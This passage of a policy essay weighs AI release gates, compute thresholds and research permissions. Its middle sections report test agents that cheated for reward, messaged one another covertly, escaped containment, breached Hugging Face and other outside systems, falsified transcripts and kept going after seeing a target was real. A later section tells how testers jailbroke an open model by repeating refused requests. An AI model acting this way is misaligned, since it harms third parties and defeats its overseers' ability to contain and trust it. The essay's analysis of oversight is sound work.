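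The department's best reply may be to point to *distillation*, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy with similar abilities. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of this. But according to the essay, export law doesn't treat finished software as a release of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct one from the other. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, but barred ordinary users from every country, including allies. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

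Kessler defended the decision to Congress, saying that it rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and that a letter of this kind, unlike a licence, didn't need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He expected more rules on frontier models, but doubted that more regulation would improve national security. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

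There is a case for acting fast and in private when attackers can turn a model already on sale into a hacking tool. Weeks of public consultation would leave the tool in their hands, and a detailed explanation might spread the technique. But an emergency power can be quick and still have rules. For clinical holds, the FDA has published the grounds for imposing one and a deadline for replying to sponsors. Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no deadline by which it would get a reply.

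The framework that the June order called for could have filled this gap. Officials finalised it in August but hadn't released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, asked which models it covered and who had seen it. The NSA can justify hiding its test questions, since developers could otherwise train their models to score well or badly on them, but it's harder to see why the procedure should be secret.

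### What the proposals would change

Two days before Lutnick's letter arrived, Anthropic had published a plan to give the government legal power to block AI releases. Amodei's accompanying essay compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He bases his proposal mainly on the FAA. A qualified outsider would test each sufficiently large AI model, and the government could block or reverse its release if it posed unacceptable risks in any of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

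The detailed plan is milder than the comparison suggests. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that developers test their own models, publish a risk report at least every six months, and regularly have an independent evaluator review it. Under one enforcement option, an agency could act if the developer hadn't completed this work, the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time and access, or an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer, stop it from deploying further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

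Under Anthropic's option, a developer could release a new model unless the agency had found a violation. This is closer to a clinical hold than to a type certificate, because the agency has to act to stop a release that would otherwise go ahead. Anthropic's option would still be much stronger than any current American law on AI.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had the staff and expertise. CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

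Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would test models but couldn't block their release, even if it finished on time. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that the arrangement "is not really a gate". Publicity and lawsuits might discipline a developer in ordinary cases, but neither can undo a catastrophe. Khan adds that the deadline rule would bind developers least when the evaluator was busiest. Congress removed a similar rule from drug law in 1962.

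OpenAI proposes a gate for one customer, the federal government. Agencies would ban frontier systems from government computers unless the systems had undergone a recognised safety evaluation. Health insurers' lists of covered drugs have a similar effect, but insurers pay for a much larger share of drugs than the government does of AI.

The two companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace those that cover the same risks. Anthropic would accept that only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strictest measures in its own plan. Khan warns that Congress could override working state laws years before CAISI has the methods to replace them.

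Older proposals by researchers are stricter. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 plan would require approval before market release. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) would require the largest AI projects to get approval twice, before large-scale training and before deployment, with monitoring afterwards. Salvador identifies several obstacles, including that it is hard to specify what must be shown about a model before release and to catch companies that deploy without approval. Hinton's call in October 2026 stated a principle without a detailed design.

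| Proposal | Which models | Who tests, and who decides on release | What it requires of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023 | Foundation models | Developers and outside auditors test; a regulator decides | Notice of large training runs |
| *Certified Safe*, 2024 | The largest AI projects | A regulator decides, using experiments on the model | Approval before large-scale training |
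| OpenAI, June 2026 | The most capable models, with no figure given | CAISI tests; the developer decides | Regular outside assessments, which would look at internal deployment |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Those of large developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Developers and independent evaluators test; an agency or court can block | Risk reports that include substantially riskier internal models |
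| Hinton, October 2026 | Not specified | Companies must show that a system is safe; an authority approves it | Research continues |

Of these, only *Certified Safe* would let a regulator stop a company from training a model. The company proposals would let outsiders see some of what happens before release, but not veto it.

### Can a law find dangerous models by counting operations?

Most of these schemes need a way to pick out the few models that deserve attention. Lawmakers have usually chosen a threshold for training compute, because a developer can estimate compute before training begins. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European figure.

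A gate that applied only above the higher figure, 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, would already miss many of the models it was meant to test. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high, so a regulator relying on outside estimates might have believed that its rule covered them.

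The problem grows because developers keep finding more efficient methods. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, the number of operations needed to train a given ability falls tenfold in about 15 months (ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years). A developer could then match today's 10<sup>26</sup> model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and would drop below the European threshold soon afterwards.

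Lawmakers could lower the compute threshold every year, but they would then cover more and more models that nobody considers dangerous. Anthropic tries to avoid this by adding a second condition. Its rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This exempts universities and start-ups, but also any small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. Few small companies can afford the largest training runs now, but that offers less protection as training becomes more efficient.

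A rule could instead depend on what a model can do, as the June order does with its test of hacking abilities. Capability is closer to what regulators care about, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule applies to it. The order relies on developers to come forward, which works only for those that want to cooperate. Because the threshold is classified, a company can't work out whether its next model will cross it. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model whose only danger was that it could help design a biological virus.

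A computation threshold is still useful as a first filter. A regulator could set it fairly low, require developers of models above it to run a standard set of tests, and require approval only for models that did badly. Anthropic suggests moving over time towards a threshold based on capabilities, and reviewing each year which developers to cover. An annual review may be too slow, since six-fold gains in a year would make any numerical threshold badly out of date before the next review.

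### Politics, capture and delay

Anthropic's history with the administration made many observers suspect a political motive for the export order. In February 2026 the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon had wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which the company is challenging in court. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked for the administration, couldn't tell whether the export order was an attack on the company or extreme caution about national security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

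The government also held back OpenAI, a company it was not fighting, which is some evidence against a purely personal motive. But it made a request to OpenAI, whereas it gave Anthropic an order backed by the threat of criminal penalties. The timing may explain part of that difference, since Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 wasn't. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell how much the quarrel with Anthropic influenced the decision.

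Londoño expects any approval agency to punish companies that the government dislikes, and thinks the danger is greater when the product generates speech. Anthropic's answer is to limit the agency's discretion. It suggests that the agency might have to ask a court to block a model, and might act only on listed violations, not its own opinion of the risk. Models with equal capabilities would face equal standards, and a developer could appeal quickly. These limits would make favouritism harder to hide, but they could slow the agency down when a danger didn't fit the list. Anthropic therefore suggests letting the agency restrict a model provisionally in an emergency, with the restriction lapsing if a court doesn't uphold it.

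A law of this kind would not by itself have prevented what happened in June, because an official who found the new procedure too slow could still have used the government's export powers instead. If Congress wants an approval law to protect developers as well as the public, it will also have to limit the government's use of other laws to take models off the market.

Critics also fear that the largest developers would end up controlling the regulator. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that suit it. The secret framework also gives large companies an advantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that had read it were large, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition from the left and the right wants the White House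 to publish the framework.

Khan sees a less obvious risk of regulatory capture in the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measurements with the developers, who would also supply much of the data. Companies that help write a benchmark help define what counts as dangerous, even if the law is neutral. Some company involvement is unavoidable, because the laboratories employ most of the experts. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having outsiders check them and leaving the final decision on them to the public body.

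A developer that picks and pays its own evaluator will prefer a lenient one, and Boeing's experience shows the danger of letting the people who certify a product depend on its maker for their pay. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Khan asks why private evaluators are necessary at all. With only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the work themselves, and they already have access to the secret intelligence that some tests require.

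Release gates would need money and people. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects the main costs to be secure computers for classified work and specialists, whom AI companies pay far more than the government does. If the agency can't hire enough specialists, its reviews will be late or shallow.

The summer's events most directly test the objection that gates delay releases. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited preview and Fable 5 was offline for 18, compared with about ten months for an ordinary FDA review of a new drug. Even so, OpenAI said publicly that it didn't want staggered releases to become the norm. A pause of a few weeks can matter to a company whose rivals may launch a better model during it. Blocking a model also keeps it from people who would use it well. The cybersecurity experts who wrote to Lutnick wanted Anthropic's models back partly because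 defenders use such models to find flaws before attackers do.

A staged release can use some of that delay to improve security. If hospitals, banks and software companies get a model first, they have a few weeks to fix the security flaws it finds before attackers can use it. The June order provides for such early access, and Anthropic had already released Mythos this way voluntarily. The public still has to wait, and companies with early access gain an advantage over those without it, so the government needs a fair way to choose them.

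The law also has to specify what happens if the regulator doesn't finish its review in time. OpenAI's plan would grant permission automatically, while Khan suggests a time-limited extension. The extension would give an overworked evaluator a chance to finish testing the model before millions of people could use it, without making the developer wait indefinitely.

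## Is AI research safe enough to leave outside the gate?

A law that controlled only the release of AI models would leave their development and testing to lighter rules, or to none. That makes sense if harm before release is small, stays inside the experiment and falls on people who agreed to the risk. Drug trials and test flights mostly meet these conditions because regulators enforce them, for instance by requiring consent or keeping prototypes away from towns. But in 2026, AI models being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into the systems of outside organisations that had not agreed to take part.

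### How OpenAI's tests reached Hugging Face

In May and June 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, and many were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around both restrictions. On 12 May one agent left a message for others in internal software they all used, and two weeks later an agent reached the internet.

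Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw signs that agents were exchanging messages and getting online. But the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted a set of hacking tests. By 8 July, agents had found new ways to exchange messages and get online.

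The tests asked agents to break into practice software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and many agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research later studied the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They seem to have attacked it mainly to find out how the tests were scored. Some did so even after noting in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task.

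From 11 July, agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained some private data and passwords, and copied private test data to a public page. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, which it does not name. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI's alarms went off on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July.

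OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It attributed the incident to a tendency to cheat for reward that its training had reinforced, and to agents persisting at impossible tasks and readily adopting one another's goals.

METR took no payment for its work, but OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that it considered how the report might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators. Unlike METR, the US investigators who examined the Gulfstream crash did not need the company's invitation.

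### Anthropic and Google find similar cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. According to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. The article also reports a similar breach by Meta.

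All of Anthropic's and Google's incidents involved hacking exercises provided by an outside firm, Irregular. The models were meant to attack fictional companies inside a simulation. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Gemini's fictional target had the same name as a real company.

| Model | What it reached | What it did on seeing signs that the target was real |
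|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One organisation's passwords and several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the system was real in all four runs, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran malicious software it had published, and a security company's passwords | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| An unreleased Claude research model | One company, after scanning about 9,000 possible targets | Stopped |
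| Gemini | Three companies | Stopped |

Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the models' values. That is partly fair, since the models were following instructions in what they took to be an exercise. But Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 went further to publish its software than an ideal model would have. The newest Claude model behaved best, which is encouraging, though six runs of different exercises can't establish a trend.

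The cause matters to a regulator because the two kinds of failure need different remedies. An inspector could have found Irregular's open internet connection before the tests began. OpenAI's agents searched for new ways out after the company closed the old ones, so only continuous monitoring could have caught them.

The victims were poorly placed to protect themselves. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. Irregular says it told the relevant laboratories in late July, but Google did not publicly confirm its incidents until 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Gemini took no information from the systems it entered, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026).

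### Tests with fewer safeguards than products

The companies' accounts describe stolen passwords and data but no injuries. This harm was small, partly because the agents were looking for test answers. Developers around the world download models from Hugging Face, so an intruder with the same control over its servers could have done much more damage. The other two conditions were not met at all, because the harm spread beyond the tests to organisations that had not consented.

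The test models also had weaker safeguards than the released products. Developers switch off some safeguards during testing to measure everything a model can do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its products would have detected the attack. A volunteer in a drug trial usually gets closer monitoring than a patient with a prescription, but the unreleased models had lighter supervision than the released ones. A release gate would have applied mainly to the versions that were already better protected.

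Courts may partly cover the research that product approval leaves out, since a company can be liable for harm even if it has sold nothing. But courts usually act after the harm, and the company may be unable to pay compensation, as TeGenero was after its drug trial went wrong.

### What Europe's AI Act exempts

European officials are now trying to apply the AI Act, a law written mainly for AI products, to accidents in testing. The Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of any model or system before it goes on the market or into service, so it matters more to companies that intend to sell what they build.

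Article 2(8) does not, however, exempt "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. Under Article 60, as adopted in 2024, a developer may run such a test before putting a product on the market if the system belongs to a listed high-risk field, such as recruitment, education or policing. Among other conditions, the developer must:

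- submit a testing plan to a national authority, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval unless national law requires an explicit answer;
- register the test and finish it within six months, or twelve with an extension;
- obtain participants' informed consent, with an exception for some law enforcement tests;
- have qualified people oversee the test, and make sure that they can reverse or disregard the system's decisions;
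- report serious incidents, and reduce the danger at once or suspend the test.

The authority can inspect the test without warning, and the developer is liable for any damage. This is close to the American system for drug trials, including the 30-day wait. But it suits a planned trial of recruitment software much better than a general-purpose model that gets out of a simulation, because the developer wouldn't have submitted a plan for the accident and the victims couldn't have consented in advance.

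The European Commission thinks the Act covers the 2026 incidents in another way. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes it as saying that developers of the most advanced models must manage serious risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 somewhat supports this view, because it requires these developers to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The Commission has also said that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library.

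Other lawyers read the Act more narrowly. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that it is product legislation, and he sees no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI never meant to sell the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so the exclusion seems to cover it.

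The Commission has a better case where the model was already on sale. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the July attack, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. If customers in Europe could use it by then, OpenAI can't easily call the later tests research "prior to" its release.

The exception for real-world testing doesn't settle the dispute, because the companies intended to test their models in a simulation. A regulator could argue that the actual conditions matter more than the intended ones. Otherwise, a company that planned a careful test on the open internet could face stricter rules than one that let a model reach the internet by mistake.

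The Commission has moved slowly towards a formal case. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the powers the Commission gained on 2 August as including the evaluation of models before release, which is part of what the lawyers dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission documents voluntarily. It judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's first requests to developers asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that officials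 were assessing the replies.

Even if the Commission wins, its strongest tools may not work well. It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but only from the European market. Such an order would also be easier to avoid than a fine. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out in Soares' article that a company can say it has shut the model down and is using a different one.

### A model can be useful without being sold

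A release gate would not have covered the internal model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had no plan to release it. A drug that never reaches patients earns its maker almost nothing, but an AI developer can benefit from a model it only uses internally.

Internal use can also be more dangerous than public use. A model used inside the company that developed it may have access to valuable code, the computers that train other models and sometimes those models' weights. It may also help build its successor, so a fault in one could affect the next. If a regulator blocked the sale of a model that had been very expensive to train, the company would have a strong reason to keep using it internally.

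Current law only partly covers developers' internal use of their own models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risk of catastrophe from such use and send summaries to the state, but officials can't forbid it. The preamble to the EU's AI Act suggests that its duties for general-purpose models don't apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes, unless these are essential to a product for others or affect people's rights.

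Company policies have a similar gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with both laws, applies to models it has released and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* was stricter even before the attack. It requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to deploy it.

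Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for a federal law doesn't make clear whether the government could stop a developer from using a model internally. An agency could prohibit "deployment of further covered models" and, in extreme cases, restrict use of models already deployed, but the proposal doesn't define deployment. The agency could argue that the prohibition covers internal use, because the proposal requires risk reports on certain models that a developer "deploys internally". The developer could reply that the definition of catastrophic risk lists "use" and "deployment" separately. The agency's reading seems slightly better, because the proposal uses the word for internal models more than once. But none of the listed remedies would stop a training run or a test.

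The proposal might also have left the 2026 incidents unreported. It would require developers to tell the government about model weights that were stolen or tampered with, catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from loss of control, and some attempts by a model to deceive its developer. Anthropic's incidents probably fit none of these categories. OpenAI's might count as deception, since METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Anthropic published the proposal before it knew about any of these incidents, and a revised version could require developers to report any unauthorised access to an outside system.

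### A research permission with conditions

One remedy is to supervise dangerous AI research roughly as the FDA supervises drug trials. Before a high-risk training run or test, the developer would tell a regulator what the model might be able to do, how it would contain the model and who would monitor it. The work could begin after a set period unless the regulator objected. The developer would have to report any escape within days, and the regulator could halt the work, as the FDA does with a clinical hold. Small models and ordinary experiments would need no permission.

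A reporting duty might have helped in 2026, when OpenAI's staff saw unauthorised internet access about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An outside authority that heard about it in early June could have asked whether the agents were also communicating, and told other companies to check their own tests. But the duty would have depended on staff recognising that what they saw was serious, and OpenAI's leaders did not recognise this at the time.

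A regulator could also investigate without being invited. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A permission could require all of this access in advance.

A permission's main weakness is that it relies on what the developer believes. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, and would presumably have told a regulator the same in good faith. The British officials who approved the TGN1412 trial similarly relied on the sponsor's misleading animal tests. An AI regulator would have to test the containment directly, much as the FAA inspects a prototype against its drawings.

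Reviewing every AI experiment would take more people than governments now have. The European unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A single OpenAI experiment launched tens of thousands of agents, so officials could never review every run. They could instead approve a testing facility and a programme of work, then carry out surprise inspections.

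Developers could also respond to a burdensome rule by testing less. All the break-ins described above happened during tests meant to reveal dangerous abilities before release. Drug law reduces the problem by making the sponsor wait only once for each IND. An AI regulator could go further and exempt tests in facilities it had already inspected, as long as the model was no more capable than those the regulator had seen there.

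OpenAI has built a private version of this system. After the July attack, it paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, while smaller runs continued. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security) reports that the company moved work to more secure environments before resuming it, and prioritized safety research. Anthropic also paused some training, according to *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026).

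In August OpenAI also announced more lasting changes, including more isolated test environments, tighter limits on access to the internet and model weights, and more computing power for monitoring models' written reasoning, so that the company could intervene sooner. It also set stricter requirements for alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends) throughout a model's lifecycle.

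TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September another OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment and the company's kill switch failed. A regulator's order to stop would have little effect if the developer couldn't carry it out. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) describes the security upgrades made after July as insufficient. OpenAI paused training of its latest models again and resumed on 1 October.

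OpenAI announced the second pause hours after disclosing that agents sent to search federal government websites over the summer had exceeded their instructions. One group of agents posted already public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The company expects to "hit pause" again as problems emerge.

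The pauses show that a leading company can stop important work for a week or two and survive. But OpenAI decides when to stop, when to resume and whether its safeguards are good enough, and its rivals don't have to follow the same rules. A public regulator could apply one standard to all of them and would not lose customers during a pause.

### Limits on research itself

Governments control some research whether or not anyone plans to sell the result. American laboratories must register with the government before holding any of dozens of listed pathogens and toxins, and staff who handle them must pass security checks. Under the Atomic Energy Act, even a university needs a licence to run a research reactor. The World Health Organization allows only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, to keep live smallpox virus, and it reviews their research.

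These rules exist because an accident can harm people who have nothing to do with the experiment. Like Hugging Face, Janet Parker had not agreed to take part in one. She was a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, and in 1978 she became the last person known to have died of smallpox.

The equivalent for AI would be a licence to train models above a certain level, a limit on how fast their abilities may grow, or a ban until researchers can control them better. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for something of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Soares summarises as an argument for a pause so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said she would bring the leading laboratories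 together to discuss it, although a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards.

The case for a limit is that supervision may not be enough. OpenAI knew about the July attack, had strengthened its defences and was watching for another escape, yet a model got out in September. If developers build models faster than they learn to contain them, approved test plans will keep failing in new ways. A pause would also give regulators time to hire staff and write the containment standards needed for research permissions.

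A limit on AI research would be harder to define than a limit on smallpox research. Inspectors can identify a virus and account for plutonium, but the same chips and methods can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Training computation is the easiest thing to measure, but it is becoming a less reliable indicator of a model's ability as methods improve. Researchers also need capable models to study how such models fail. An exemption for safety research would help, but a company could label ordinary development as safety research, much as Merrell used the label "investigational" for thalidomide.

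Past limits on research have also stopped useful work. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. This halted 21 projects, 10 of which officials later allowed to resume. The pause lasted until December 2017, far longer than the pauses AI companies have tried so far.

Politics is a larger obstacle. President Trump responded to the September calls by saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because its critics wanted to stop it from leading China. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the hacking abilities of its models soon, so a pause by a few American companies might provide little extra time. An international agreement would provide more. Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that same week to share information on AI dangers, but that falls far short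 of agreeing to slow down. A voluntary pause would also be fragile, because each company could gain by ending it first, and competition law may prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back products.

Brando Benifei, who helped to negotiate the AI Act in the European Parliament, prefers clearer rules and large fines to a ban on research. Regulators could also supervise research and restrict only part of it, as they do under the American pathogen rules. A registered laboratory can do most experiments without asking again, but it needs specific approval for a few, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to the drugs that treat it. An AI regulator could approve a developer's general programme but require separate permission to test a model's hacking skills with its safeguards off. It could refuse that permission until inspectors had tried to break out of the test environment themselves.

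## Can a release be held back or recalled when software copies cheaply?

A regulator that refuses to approve a product has to keep people from getting it, and one that approves a dangerous product by mistake has to recall it. Drug and aviation regulators can usually do both. An AI regulator's ability to do so would depend largely on who has a copy of the model's weights.

### What keeps banned drugs and aircraft out of use

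In 1937 the FDA sent nearly its whole field staff of 239 inspectors and chemists to find the poisonous sulfanilamide that Massengill had shipped. They followed sales records to wholesalers, pharmacies and patients, and recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons the company had made. Patients had already drunk the rest. Recovering over 97% of a poison prevents most of the harm it could do, but deleting the same share of an AI model's copies would prevent very little, because anyone with a remaining copy can make thousands more.

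Tracing a drug is easier now. Factories must register with the FDA, which inspects them and can stop imports at the border. Under a 2013 law, packages of prescription drugs carry serial numbers that sellers can check. The FDA generally can't order the recall of an ordinary drug, but companies nearly always agree to one when asked, because the agency can go to court to have the product seized.

Aircraft are even easier to find. Each has a serial number, a registration and a maintenance history. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX in 2019, they knew which airline operated each of the 387 in service. An airline that ignored the order would have risked its licence and its insurance. Criminals can forge the records, and in 2023 airlines learned that a London dealer had sold thousands of engine parts with false documents, but an airline cannot operate in secret.

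Many drugs are cheap to copy too, so the cost of copying doesn't explain why their sale can be controlled. Gilead charged $84,000 in the United States for a 12-week course of sofosbuvir, which cures hepatitis C. In 2014 Andrew Hill and colleagues estimated that a factory could make the same course for $68 to $136. Competitors could even look up the molecule in Gilead's patents. Americans still got the drug from Gilead because courts enforced the patents, doctors wrote the prescriptions and insurers paid only for the approved product.

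Control weakens when buyers can bypass those institutions. Carpenter and Ezell mention people who take dietary supplements or grow their own cannabis to treat themselves. In December 2024 the FDA warned several websites that were selling retatrutide, an obesity drug that Eli Lilly was still testing, under the label "research use only". Buyers there needed no doctor, pharmacist or insurer. Most people who use AI don't need them either, so an AI regulator would have much less help than the FDA.

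### Switching off a hosted model

The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it faster than a drug company can recall a pill. The programmer Willison (2026) timed the June withdrawal of Fable 5 with a script that sent the model a greeting about every minute. The model stopped answering less than five hours after the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic. The error message included a suggestion to use an older model, Opus 4.8.

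A shutdown like this leaves no copies with customers, but it can't undo what the model has already produced. If an attacker used it to write a hacking tool, the tool would still work. The government also needs legal power over the company. An American official can't switch off a server in China, and would have to block access to it or penalise Americans who used it.

### An open-weight release is permanent

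*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that after releasing an open-weight model, a developer permanently loses the power to monitor users, ban them, or withdraw the model. Some users want open-weight models for that reason. A hospital could run one without sending patients' records to an outside company, and the developer couldn't later change or discontinue it.

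A model's weights are easy to pass on. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Stored at one byte each, as is common, they take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and downloads in about 43 minutes at one gigabit per second.

Z.ai knew that the model's hacking skills made the release risky. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company first gave access only to selected security partners. After two weeks of testing, Z.ai published the weights under a licence that permits almost any use. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work. The screening and monitoring systems run alongside the model, so a person who downloads the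 weights can leave them out.

Safety training may fail too. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but AISI got a similar result with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. When the model refused a hacking task, the testers repeated the request a few times until it agreed.

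The Spanish-language article *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who found that more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does slightly, but attackers seldom disclose which tools they used.

A regulator could not reverse a mistaken open-weight release, so it would need stronger evidence before allowing one than before allowing a hosted release. It could also require developers to offer a model as a hosted service for several months before releasing its weights, so that they could still withdraw it if serious problems appeared.

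### A withheld model does not stay on the shelf

Carpenter and Ezell observe that a drug that never reaches the market sits on the "shelf", with little risk that anyone will seize it for another use. They see no such protection for AI models, because others can steal the weights or develop something similar. They therefore ask whether developers should need approval before a large training run, before some later modifications, or even to operate a data centre that stores regulated models.

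In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later somebody posted a download link on a public forum. Weights can also be stolen in other ways, and in 2024 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, listed 38 distinct methods of attacking stored weights. A regulator's refusal to approve a model could make theft more likely by showing foreign intelligence agencies which model was worth stealing. The regulator would need the power to set security rules for the weights of a model it had refused, and perhaps to order the developer to delete them.

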